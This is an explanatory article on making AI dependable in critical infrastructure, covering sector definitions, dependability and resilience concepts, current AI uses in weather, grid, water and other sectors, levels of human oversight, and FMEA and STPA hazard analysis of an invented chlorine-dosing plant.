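# Engineering dependable AI for critical infrastructure

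## Critical infrastructure, AI and the meaning of resilience

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, waterworks, railways, telephone networks, hospitals and payment systems. The companies and public bodies that run these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, find failing equipment and advise control-room staff, and some let it adjust equipment directly. Most of this AI is machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by an engineer, as ordinary control programs do. Large language models, which generate text, are one kind of machine learning. They are often used to run AI agents, which act through software or equipment as well as giving answers.

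The engineers who install such software have to do more than make it accurate. Water must still reach the taps when the model is wrong, when its server is down, and when the river behaves in a way not found in the records. This depends at least as much on the pumps, the staff, the backup controller and the procedures around the model as on the model itself.

### What counts as critical

Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress legally defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The British definition, on the National Protective Security Authority's *Contact Us* page, is also based on the consequences of loss, but unlike the US definition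 it counts the essential workers who operate the assets as part of the infrastructure. British practice also includes some civil nuclear and chemical sites that no essential service depends on, because of the danger they pose to the public.

Governments turn these definitions into lists of sectors, and the lists differ. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16, including commercial facilities, critical manufacturing and dams, which have no separate entries in the British or EU lists. Britain has 14 sectors. The government added the newest, data centres, in September 2024, the first addition since space and defence in 2015 (ITPro, *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*, 2024). The National Protective Security Authority's page gives the total as 13 but lists 14. The EU's Critical Entities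 Resilience Directive of 2022 has 11 sectors. It separates banking from financial market infrastructure and drinking water from waste water, and it has no entry for chemicals or defence.

These differences have practical effects. In *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, Brown, Brown and White (2026) advise American companies to work out whether they operate in one of the 16 sectors, because those that do are likely to fall under new federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. But not every asset in a sector is critical, and governments have struggled to identify those that are. The US Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations individually.

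Partly in response, American policy moved from protecting listed assets towards keeping functions going. According to the Congressional Research Service, this second approach aims to make any single component less critical through redundancy, contingency plans and a better understanding of how systems depend on one another. That aim suits AI well. An operator can more usefully ask what happens to the service when the model stops, and how to reduce the effect, than whether the model is a critical asset, which leads to arguments about definitions.

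### Operational technology and where AI sits in it

Engineers distinguish office computing from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A fault in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve, whereas a fault in an office system may lose a document.

The usual map of OT is the Purdue model, which stacks a plant's devices and networks in levels from 0, the equipment itself, to 5, the corporate network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote jointly and arranged around four principles, places typical AI uses on these levels. In condensed form:

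| Level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies the data that trains models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the supervisory systems behind them | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
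| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production management | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of OT and IT data together |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, while language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Inside the plant, models act directly on equipment only at level 1. At levels 2 and 3, a person receives the output and decides what to do.

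An invented waterworks, the "dosing example", illustrates the layers. A chlorine probe and a dosing pump are at level 0. A programmable logic controller at level 1 runs the pump at the last dose it received. At level 2, an AI calculates a new dose every five minutes and sends it to the controller, while operators watch on a screen. The historian, a database at level 3, holds the years of readings used to train the AI. If the AI fails, a simpler rule-based controller takes over, and if that also fails, the staff can dose by hand.

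The AI in this hypothetical plant sits at level 2 but changes the dose without anyone's approval, which is more autonomy than CISA's table describes for that level. A model's Purdue level therefore identifies its location but not its authority, meaning what it may do without a person's consent. Location and authority are easy to confuse on a network diagram.

### Reliability, availability, robustness, dependability, resilience

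Vendors use these five words almost interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard attempt to define most of them, and it gave the computing field a common vocabulary.

The taxonomy starts from a chain of causes. A *fault*, such as a fouled chlorine probe, may lie dormant for months. When it becomes active, it produces an *error*, which is a wrong value inside the system, such as a chlorine reading in the controller's memory that is too high. If the error affects the service users receive, the result is a *failure*, and under-chlorinated water leaves the works. Many errors never cause a failure. The chain also repeats at each scale, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If the AI sets a wrong dose, the AI has failed, but this is only a fault in the waterworks,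 and engineers can still prevent it from causing the waterworks to fail.

They have four means of doing so: preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what effects they will have. Avižienis and colleagues consider none of the four sufficient alone, because each is a human activity and therefore imperfect.

*Dependability* was originally defined as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A second definition can serve as a test: a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The term covers availability, reliability, safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability. These attributes can conflict. Stopping the chlorine pump at the first odd reading protects consumers from an overdose, but it also stops disinfection.

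The separate properties are easiest to grasp from systems that have one and lack another.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Availability* is readiness for correct service, and engineers usually express it as the share of time the system is working. Take a special-order transformer that runs for ten years on average before it fails and takes two years to replace. It is more than 99% likely to run for a given month without failing, so it is reliable. Its long-run availability is 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%, which is too low for a grid operator to accept without a spare.

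A system can be available but lack *robustness*, the ability to keep working correctly when inputs or conditions vary. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand might give good answers for all but a few minutes of a mild year. Its availability would be excellent, but that would not indicate whether its forecasts would be accurate in a heatwave hotter than anything in its training data.

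Robustness is in turn narrower than dependability. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which excludes internal ones. A controller may tolerate noisy sensors, lost messages and power dips, and still crash every week because its own software leaks memory.

The last gap matters most for infrastructure. Engineers judge dependability against a specification, which lists the classes of fault to expect and the environment the system will work in. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight two-way distinctions (natural or human-made, internal or external, and so on), find 31 likely combinations, and leave the user to decide which belong in the specification. Suppose a waterworks control system meets its specification for twenty years, and then a flood that the specification did not list submerges the control room. If no one can run the pumps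 by hand, the service stops and does not resume. The control system was dependable, but the waterworks lacked *resilience*, the ability to keep an essential service going through a disruption, at a reduced level if necessary, and to recover.

The meaning of resilience is not fully settled. Avižienis and colleagues mention the term only in passing, as a synonym for fault tolerance. Infrastructure policy uses it more broadly to mean continued service when assets are stressed beyond their normal design limits. The broader sense is more useful here because AI failures often arise in conditions the designers did not account for.

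Current American planning uses resilience in the broad sense. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes a programme with two objectives, isolation and recovery. Operators should be able to cut their OT off from outside suppliers, telecommunications and business networks, keep serving critical customers while isolated, and restore damaged systems before reconnecting. A plant whose AI runs on a vendor's servers would lose the AI when it isolated its OT, so it could meet these objectives only if it can operate without the AI.

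### Measuring resilience

Earthquake engineers developed a simple picture for comparing how well systems come through a shock. Plot the level of service against time, with normal service at 100%. When the shock comes the line drops, runs along the bottom for a while and climbs back. The area between the normal line and the actual one is the service lost. If *Q(t)* is the fraction of normal service at time *t*, the loss is

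L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

taken from the start of the disruption until full recovery. The unit is the service-hour, equal to one hour with no service at all. For a sudden drop of depth *d* that lasts *h* hours, followed by a straight-line recovery over *r* hours, the area is a rectangle plus a triangle:

L = d × (h + r/2)

A short, deep drop in service can do less harm than a long, shallow one. If service falls to 60% for 5 hours and then recovers steadily over 10, the depth is 0.4 and the loss is 0.4 × (5 + 5) = 4 service-hours. If service falls to 20% for 1 hour and recovers steadily over 2, the loss is 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6 service-hours, less than half as much. With the same 2-hour recovery, service would have to stay at 20% for 4 hours to cause the same loss as the shallower drop.

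Half of the loss in each incident occurs during recovery. An operator who works only on preventing failures does not address that half or much of the other half.

The measure's weakness is that it treats all lost service as equal. Ten hours at 90% and one hour at zero both lose one service-hour, but the hour at zero would be worse for a hospital with half an hour of battery power. Suppose that real harm begins only when service falls below 50%, as it might in a water network that needs a minimum pressure to keep contamination out. The first incident stays above 50%. The second spends an hour at 20% and another 45 minutes climbing to 50%, so it does harm for an hour and three quarters and now ranks as the worse of the two. Operators therefore need to know the lowest level of service and the time spent below any known threshold, as well as the area.

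The curve also describes one incident at a time, so the analysis has to account for frequency separately. An incident that causes a loss of 4 service-hours once every five years averages 0.8 service-hours lost a year, while one that causes a loss of 1.6 twice a year averages 3.2.

### What sets learned components apart

Control software failed long before machine learning, and most of the taxonomy above applies unchanged to AI models. But some assumptions that engineers make about ordinary control software don't hold for learned components.

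The first of these concerns where the behaviour comes from. In the invented dosing example, the rule-based controller might contain a line that raises the dose by 5% whenever the chlorine left in the treated water falls below a set value. An engineer can read, question and change that line. The AI uses thousands of numbers fitted to past readings, and no single number determines how it responds to cold weather. To correct a mistake, engineers usually have to retrain the model, which may alter its response to conditions it previously handled well. The quality of the plant's sensor records also becomes a safety matter, since two years of falsely low readings from one probe would affect how the trained controller behaves.

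A model can also get worse while its software stays the same. CISA warns of drift, the loss of accuracy that follows when new data no longer resemble the training data, for instance after a change in the production process. A new upstream reservoir would have the same effect. Developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and staff may be unable to reproduce a failure they are investigating.

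An AI model can also fail without any error message. When a conventional controller loses its sensor, it typically detects the loss and raises an alarm. A model given readings from muddy floodwater for the first time returns a dose in the right units and within the usual range, but the dose is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this an *unsignaled failure*. (They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.) Ordinary software has unsignaled failures too, and a badly chosen threshold in the rule-based controller would also under-dose without raising an alarm. But an engineer can go through a short list of rules and work out in advance where they will fail. That is rarely possible with a learned model, so something outside the model has to detect its failures. If treated water in the dosing example takes 40 minutes to reach the next chlorine probe, the AI will have issued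 eight doses before anyone can check the first against a measurement.

Outside checks can also raise false alarms. CISA lists false alarms from AI among the risks to a plant because they cause needless shutdowns and make the people who must respond to real alarms less attentive.

The biggest difference is in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues define failure as a departure from what the system is meant to do, which a written specification may describe badly. People may then recognise a failure only from its consequences. Engineers can specify a short control program almost completely. They generally cannot do this for a learned component, and often they chose learning because nobody could write down, for example, how rainfall, temperature, river sediment and demand together determine the right dose. Instead, they have past records and a target, such as having 95% of doses fall within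 10% of what an expert would choose. The target does not limit the other 5%, which might be slight excesses on quiet nights or every dose during a flood.

Running two identical units, a common protection against hardware failure, is also much less effective against errors in an AI model. The method assumes that the units fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues point out that it does not work for permanent design faults, which call for separately designed units. Two copies of one model on separate servers will keep the system running if one server fails, but both will produce the same wrong dose for the same floodwater. This is a good reason to use a different kind of controller as the fallback in the dosing example.

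An unsignaled failure lengthens the time at the bottom of the resilience curve, because nobody has started to fix it. CISA lists longer recovery among the effects of models that staff cannot explain, and warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's old controller caused ten small dips a year, each losing 0.2 service-hours, for a total of 2. An AI replaces it and causes only two such dips a year, but once every five years it fails in a way that takes days to understand and loses 10 service-hours. The average yearly loss is now 0.4 + 2, or 2.4 service-hours, which is 20% more than before even though there are 80% fewer small dips.

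## Where infrastructure operators use AI, and how much it controls

The harm an AI failure does to a service depends largely on how much the AI controls. When a demand forecast stops arriving, control-room staff lose information but still control the grid. A pump whose AI controller stops, however, may stay at its last setting until someone notices.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four forms of human oversight for AI systems that act. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. A fully automated system acts within preset safety limits without routine human involvement. Under *human-in-command*, people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation, and this can apply on top of any of the other three forms.

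The invented dosing example shows why the difference between approval and override matters. Its AI changes the chlorine dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Approving every change would leave an operator time for little else. An operator who only watches and can override the AI is free to do other work, but on a quiet night may not look at the screen for an hour. The AI would make 12 changes unseen in that time, even though the plant would still formally have a human on the loop.

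Sharma and Pursiainen's pairing of these forms with different tasks is a recommendation, not a record of what operators do. Their scheme also omits much of the AI now in service, which only produces forecasts or warnings. People or other software then decide how to respond.

### Weather forecasts

Grid operators use temperature forecasts to estimate heating demand, and wind and sunshine forecasts to estimate generation. Transport and water companies plan around storms. AI has been part of daily weather forecasting since 2025, and the agencies that run it publish a good deal about how it works.

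On 1 July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, began running an AI ensemble beside its physics-based system. An ensemble is a set of slightly varied forecasts, here 51, whose spread indicates the range of possible weather. The AI starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, rather than directly from weather observations (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF had been feeding such estimates every six hours to a simpler AI model, which makes one forecast at a time, since that model went into operation in February.

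The ensemble forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. ECMWF's list of its outputs includes rain, snowfall, the sunlight reaching the ground and the wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a large turbine's hub. The ensemble controls nothing, and users receive both sets of forecasts and choose between them.

If the AI stopped, the physics-based forecasts would continue, and their resolution is finer than the AI's (9 km against 31 km). The AI needs the physics-based system for a fresh starting point, so it provides an additional forecast but not an independent backup.

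This dependence affected ECMWF's 2026 upgrade of its physics-based system. The existing AI ensemble gave worse forecasts when it started from the new system's data, so engineers trained a second version of the AI partly on that data and switched both systems over on the same day, 12 May. If the new AI had performed badly, going back to the old AI without also reverting the physics-based system would have meant accepting the worse forecasts. An electricity company that feeds weather data into its own demand model is in a similar position, except that it does not control the date of the upgrade.

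The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) deployed its own AI models in December 2025. It runs a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the single-forecast model as a Google model that NOAA trained further. TechSpot reports that a spokesperson for NOAA's National Weather Service said the AI supplements the older models and draws partly on their data. Here too, the physics-based forecasts would continue without the AI.

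Both agencies claim better accuracy. ECMWF reports gains of "up to 20%" over leading physics-based models, which is the best result among many measures. In NOAA's early results, reported in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, so its six-day forecast is roughly as good as the older ensemble's five-day forecast. NOAA also found that the hybrid consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles, which is a practical argument for keeping the old system running.

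The developers ran these tests themselves. The American claims became easier for outsiders to check on 17 June 2026, when the agency began publishing plots that compare the AI forecasts with observations. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced the change. The same agency produces the plots, but anyone with weather records can repeat the comparison. Good average scores don't show how well the models perform in record-breaking weather, when infrastructure operators need them most.

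### Forecasting, inspection and fault-finding on the grid

Electricity operators must match generation to demand continuously, so they forecast demand, or *load*. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two time scales. Forecasts from minutes to hours ahead help staff balance supply and demand in real time. Forecasts from hours to days ahead let them schedule reserves before a spike in demand that might otherwise force rolling blackouts.

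The argument for AI here is that older forecasting models are becoming less accurate. Verdict reports a growing gap, now in the hundreds of megawatts, between older models' load forecasts and actual demand. In the same article, David Adkins of the network company National Grid tells Power Technology, another trade publication, that wind and solar power make traditional forecasting and control less effective. These are trade-press claims from people who are introducing the technology, and the article includes no independent measurements.

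Losing the AI forecast would rarely cause a blackout directly. Suppose a grid operator holds 900 MW of spare generation to cover errors in its AI forecast, and would need 1,200 MW with its older model. If the AI stops at noon, staff must find another 300 MW before the evening peak. This is easy if a spare plant can start within two hours. If the only spare plant takes ten hours, they have to import power, pay customers to use less, or get through the evening with less spare generation than they need. A forecast error that nobody notices is more dangerous, because staff don't start looking for extra generation.

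An AI forecast that is nominally advice may also strongly influence operations. If scheduling software uses the forecast to produce a plan for every power station, and an engineer approves that plan each morning with little scrutiny, then in practice the forecast determines which stations run, even though the AI has no formal authority over them.

Some utilities are also "testing out" AI for inspection and office work, according to an article in the trade magazine POWER. The article describes models that check camera images for cracked poles or bent switch parts, software that compares company records with what crews find in the field, and chatbots that tell customers when their power may return. If the camera system stopped, crews would go back to finding cracked poles on their normal patrols or after the poles fell.

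The research organisation RAND says that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means disconnecting the damaged section, which is a physical action. But RAND names no operator and doesn't explain whether the AI opens the switches or only tells staff where the fault is.

Fast automatic control does not necessarily involve AI. Grids have long relied on protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current or voltage passes a set limit. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional relays as having fixed settings and treats settings that adapt to conditions as a research direction. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but an operator could meet that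 need with conventional controls.

Other uses of AI on the grid are further from being in service. Argonne National Laboratory and other US laboratories have built an AI model of the power grid. According to MeriTalk, an Argonne manager said that in demonstration projects the model did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. At that rate, an hour's calculation would take about a second, and staff could examine far more possible line failures before a storm. The figure is the laboratory's own and does not measure accuracy.

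Nazari and colleagues also review studies in which AI predicts power cuts, sends out repair crews or reconnects parts of a damaged network. They warn that reported accuracies above 90% often come from simplified tasks, such as predicting only whether there will be an outage. Predictions for a particular hour or day, or further ahead, often score below 80%. Even the higher figure can mean little when outages are rare. In an invented district with outages on 18 days a year, a program that always predicts "no outage" would be right on the other 347 days, so it would be 95% accurate while missing every outage.

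### AI that acts in buildings, and RAND's cold week

AI that changes energy use without human approval is easier to find on the customer's side of the electricity meter. RAND describes two applications that have started to come into use in recent years. *Load reduction* automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to hold their temperature with less energy. *Load shifting* moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a load of laundry until the evening.

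RAND's researchers wanted to know whether these systems would help when a grid is short of power. The best data came from Europe, so they modelled one very cold week there, when heating demand strained supply. They also modelled a third application, the automatic control of wind-farm turbines.

| Application | Energy reserves | Costs and demand |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | More than doubled | Average costs about 10% lower |
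| Load shifting | Improved | Little effect on prices; fewer sharp swings in demand |
| Wind-turbine control | No result reported | Almost no savings |

These results evidently come from *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first searched the scientific literature for AI applications in the grids of the United States, the EU, China and Britain, then tested applications in PyPSA, a software model of a power system. Such a model calculates how the available power stations can meet demand at the lowest cost, so researchers can compare a week with the AI's effect to one without it.

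The doubled reserves and the 10% saving therefore come from a simulation, and nobody measured them in real buildings during a real cold spell. A week in which heating strains the grid is the ideal test for software that saves heating energy, so the results may overstate the effect of load reduction over a whole year. They may also understate the benefit of turbine control, whose small gains would add up over many windy days. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side of the meter was effective, but add that this may be due to the limitations of their approach. They also found that combining applications did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect.

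The largest benefit in the study also creates a risk. If one building's controller stops, its ordinary thermostat takes over, with little effect on the grid. Failure matters more once planners count on thousands of controllers. Suppose a grid has 2,000 MW in reserve on its coldest evening, and load reduction by the AI controllers raises this to 4,200 MW. The planners then close 2,500 MW of old power stations, which leaves 1,700 MW in reserve as long as the AI works. If it fails, the grid is 500 MW short and some customers must be cut off.

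Such a failure is also more likely on a very cold evening than on a mild one. RAND notes that AI may make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data barely covers, and a record cold spell is one such emergency. A planner could reasonably count on the 10% saving in ordinary weeks but refuse to use the extra reserve to justify closing any power station. RAND also raises a separate concern about shared failures if many grid operators adopt AI at once.

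### Water, transport, communications, health care and finance

Outside the electricity sector, Sharma and Pursiainen focus on *embodied* AI, meaning AI in robots and vehicles that sense and move through the physical world. They describe types of machine more than particular installations, so their paper covers what engineers have built, but not how widely operators have adopted it.

In water and wastewater, crawling robots, drones and underwater vehicles inspect structures that are dangerous or impossible for people to reach. These machines need two separate entries for authority, one for control over their own movement and one for control over the water supply. A robot in a pipe may steer itself without anyone's approval, but it has no control over the supply. If it breaks down, the inspection is late, but the water keeps flowing unless the robot is blocking the pipe. The AI in the invented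 dosing example controls no movement of its own, but every decision it makes changes people's drinking water.

Communications companies can use the same kinds of machine to inspect their equipment, including equipment on the seabed, and losing one of these machines has similarly mild consequences. Many organisations run their AI on rented cloud servers, so an outage at one provider could stop a utility's forecast and a hospital's chatbot at the same time, even though neither organisation's own equipment had failed.

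Transport differs because steering the vehicle is the service. Sharma and Pursiainen list self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships, which navigate in real time. When the AI in such a vehicle fails, something else must take over at once, and what counts as safe depends on the vehicle. A train can brake and wait, since signalling keeps other trains away. A car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger, and a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts.

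The health-care examples are delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery. On a typical surgical platform, the instruments follow the surgeon's hands, so the AI, if there is any, may control very little. A porter can take over from a broken delivery robot, but if a surgical platform fails during an operation, the team needs the instruments and skill to finish by another method.

Sharma and Pursiainen find little use of robots in banking and finance beyond branch security and surveillance, where a person supervises them. Most of the sector's AI is software, so this finding covers little of it. A fraud-detection model, for example, can block a card payment without anyone's approval, because the customer is waiting at the till. If the model stops working, the bank can approve payments unchecked, apply a few fixed rules, or refuse all payments. Approving payments unchecked risks losing money to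 fraud, while refusing them all turns a fault in a checking tool into a failure of the payment service and leaves customers unable to buy food or fuel.

All these sectors also depend on electricity. Nazari and colleagues cite two blackouts in 2025, one in Spain and Portugal in April and one in California, that disrupted transport and communications. They do not attribute either blackout to AI. But because power failures disrupt other sectors, a hospital or railway that uses no AI still has reason to care how much the grid's AI controls.

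### What the adoption figures measure

General statements about AI adoption are easy to find. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, which introduces a research programme, calls AI "integral" to how the American energy sector plans, operates, monitors and defends its infrastructure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that organisations already apply AI to energy security. These statements are hard to use because they don't distinguish a chatbot from a system that controls equipment.

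POWER's article reports that in an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives, 96% called AI a strategic focus for their companies, and 42% were still in the exploratory or early stages of implementation. The article's author works for an engineering services company and does not say who ran the survey. The sample includes oil, gas and renewables companies as well as utilities. The executives were probably not a random sample, and even if they were, the 42% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The other 58% do not necessarily have AI running their equipment, because a company well past the early stages may use it only for billing.

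Better data may come from regulation. The European Commission's *AI and the energy sector* describes a 2025 report with data from European companies that run local electricity networks, but that report is about how they are implementing the EU's AI Act. None of these sources gives the figure an engineer would most want, for any sector: the share of sites where an AI can change an equipment setting without approval.

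The evidence supports a rough division between uses where AI advises and uses where it acts. It advises in weather forecasting, load forecasting and inspection. It already acts in heating and cooling buildings, shifting electricity use, and steering robots and vehicles. Published descriptions of its use for transmission line faults are too vague to place that use in either group. The consequences in the table below assume that staff notice the loss. Except for the weather entry, they are engineering inferences, not records of actual outages.

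| Sector | Use | Authority | Consequence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | ECMWF and NOAA forecasts, in daily operation | Advises | Physics-based forecasts continue |
| Electricity | Load forecasting, in use | Advises, though schedules may follow it closely | Return to older models; more reserve needed |
| Electricity | Camera inspection of equipment, in trials | Advises | Staff find damage later |
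| Electricity customers | Control of heating, cooling and timing of use, coming into service | Acts without approval | Slight for one building; possible shortage if planners rely on thousands |
| Water | Inspection robots | Steers itself; no control of supply | Late inspection |
| Water | Chlorine dosing (invented example) | Acts without approval | Rule-based controller takes over, then manual dosing |
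| Transport | Self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships | Steers the vehicle | Vehicle must reach a safe state at once |
| Communications | Inspection robots, including undersea | Steers itself; no control of the network | Late inspection |
| Health care | Delivery robots | Steers itself | Porters take over |
| Health care | Robot-assisted surgery | Usually follows the surgeon | Team finishes by another method |
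| Finance | Fraud checks on card payments | Can block a payment | Unchecked fraud or refused payments, depending on the fallback |

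## Analysing how the AI could fail and deciding what it may control

To limit what an AI controls, an operator first has to work out what it could do wrong. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology starts with the earlier question of whether the plant needs AI at all. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work and published it in December 2025 with two other American agencies and one each from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

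Its four principles are to understand AI and train staff in its risks, to consider whether and how AI fits the plant, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Under the second principle, the agencies advise operators to compare AI with other technologies and to check whether an established tool would do the job before trying something newer. They also advise operators to ask whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system.

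The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company whose AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so the AI can be compared fairly with simpler tools. If a simple vibration alarm would already cut downtime by 20%, the company has to justify the AI's cost and complexity by the remaining five percentage points.

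The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. Where AI does update control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person has to step in. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant.

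The guidance is voluntary, and too general to show how one bad reading would affect a particular waterworks. Engineers use hazard analysis for that.

### The dosing example in figures

The dosing example and its numbers are invented. The permitted chlorine residual, meaning the chlorine left after some has reacted with substances in the water, is 0.5 to 2.0 mg/l. Too little leaves people exposed to microbes, and too much can be harmful. The AI aims for a residual of 1.0 mg/l. On an ordinary day, the pump adds 2.0 mg/l and reactions in the water use up 1.0 mg/l.

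Treated water takes 40 minutes to reach the chlorine probe and 60 to reach the first customer. The AI sets a new dose every five minutes, so it has set 12 doses by the time water treated with the first one reaches a customer.

Switching to a fallback controller does not correct water that is already in the pipe. Suppose the AI starts under-dosing at noon, the probe raises the alarm at 12:40, and the rule-based fallback takes over at once with the right dose. The water under-dosed during those 40 minutes will still reach the first customer from 13:00 to 13:40 unless staff close the outlet valve within 20 minutes of the alarm.

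### Listing what each part can do wrong

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the more traditional of two methods that suit this plant. Engineers divide the system into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and trace each failure to its effect on the whole. A stricter version covers only the failures that could cause a critical loss. The table applies FMEA to the five most obvious problems in the invented plant and gives a design requirement for each.

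| Failure | Effect | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe sticks at one reading | AI keeps correcting in the same direction until the water is out of limits | Second probe of a different type; alarm if the two disagree or either reading stops fluctuating |
| Drift, from a slowly fouling probe or a change in the river | Residual moves away from the target while the screen looks normal | Weekly hand test of the water, compared with the probe and with the AI's prediction |
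| Inputs outside the operating range, such as floodwater | Dose looks plausible but is wrong | Check of inputs against the training data, with handover to the fallback when they don't match |
| Manipulated data | AI doses for conditions that don't exist | One probe wired directly to the local controller, bypassing the network the AI uses |
| Lost communications | Pump stays at the last setting it received | Each AI command expires after ten minutes, and the fallback takes over |

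The stuck probe shows how quickly this can go wrong. It freezes at 1.2 mg/l while the AI is aiming for 1.0, so the AI cuts the dose by 0.05 mg/l. The reading doesn't change, so the AI makes the same cut every five minutes. After ten cuts, or 50 minutes, the water leaving the pump has a residual of 0.5 mg/l, and the next cut takes it below the limit while the screen still shows 1.2.

An alert operator might notice that the reading isn't responding to the cuts, but not before minute 45, because the probe is 40 minutes downstream. By then the dose would be about to reach the limit. A second probe, or an alarm for a reading that has lost its usual small fluctuations, would give more warning.

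The fallback wouldn't help either, because the rule-based controller uses the same stuck probe. Without a trustworthy chlorine reading, the fallback therefore has to dose in fixed proportion to the flow. This requirement is easy to miss when analysing the parts one at a time.

Drift is slower but can have the same result. If fouling makes the probe read another 0.02 mg/l too high each week, then after 25 weeks the AI will be holding the reading at 1.0 mg/l while the true residual is 0.5 mg/l. A weekly hand test would show an error of 0.1 mg/l by the fifth week.

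Checking the operating range is difficult because inputs can be familiar separately but new in combination. For example, the training records may include very cold water and very muddy water but never both together, and a check on each input separately would pass that combination.

Manipulation needs a different defence, because an attacker can choose values that pass every plausibility check. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI without giving it a persistent connection back in. This suits an AI that only gives advice, but one that sets doses needs a route back to the controller, and engineers have to defend that route as well as the data.

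A known weakness of FMEA is that it studies parts separately. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. In one of their examples, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move.

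### Asking when a command is unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The STPA handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as all cars do on a ferry. The disabled cars could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

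The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, which in the invented plant are illness and an interrupted supply. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. For example, "water leaves the works with a residual outside 0.5 to 2.0 mg/l" is a hazard, and a stuck probe is one possible cause of it.

Next they draw the control structure. Managers set the limits, operators supervise, the AI sends doses to the local controller, the controller runs the pump, and the probe reports the result. They then ask how each command in the drawing could become unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) gives four ways, which are listed in the first column of the table below, and the rest of the table applies them to the AI's dose command.

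| How the command is unsafe | In the invented plant | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Floodwater arrives and the AI doesn't raise the dose | A minimum dose, independent of the AI, that rises as the water gets muddier |
| Given when it causes a hazard | AI raises the dose while a technician has the probe out for cleaning | Staff switch to manual dosing first, and the controller then ignores the AI |
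| Too early, too late or out of order | A slow server delivers two doses in the wrong order, and the older one takes effect | Numbered and timed commands; the controller rejects old ones |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The link fails, and the pump keeps its speed as the flow drops in the evening | Each command expires after ten minutes |

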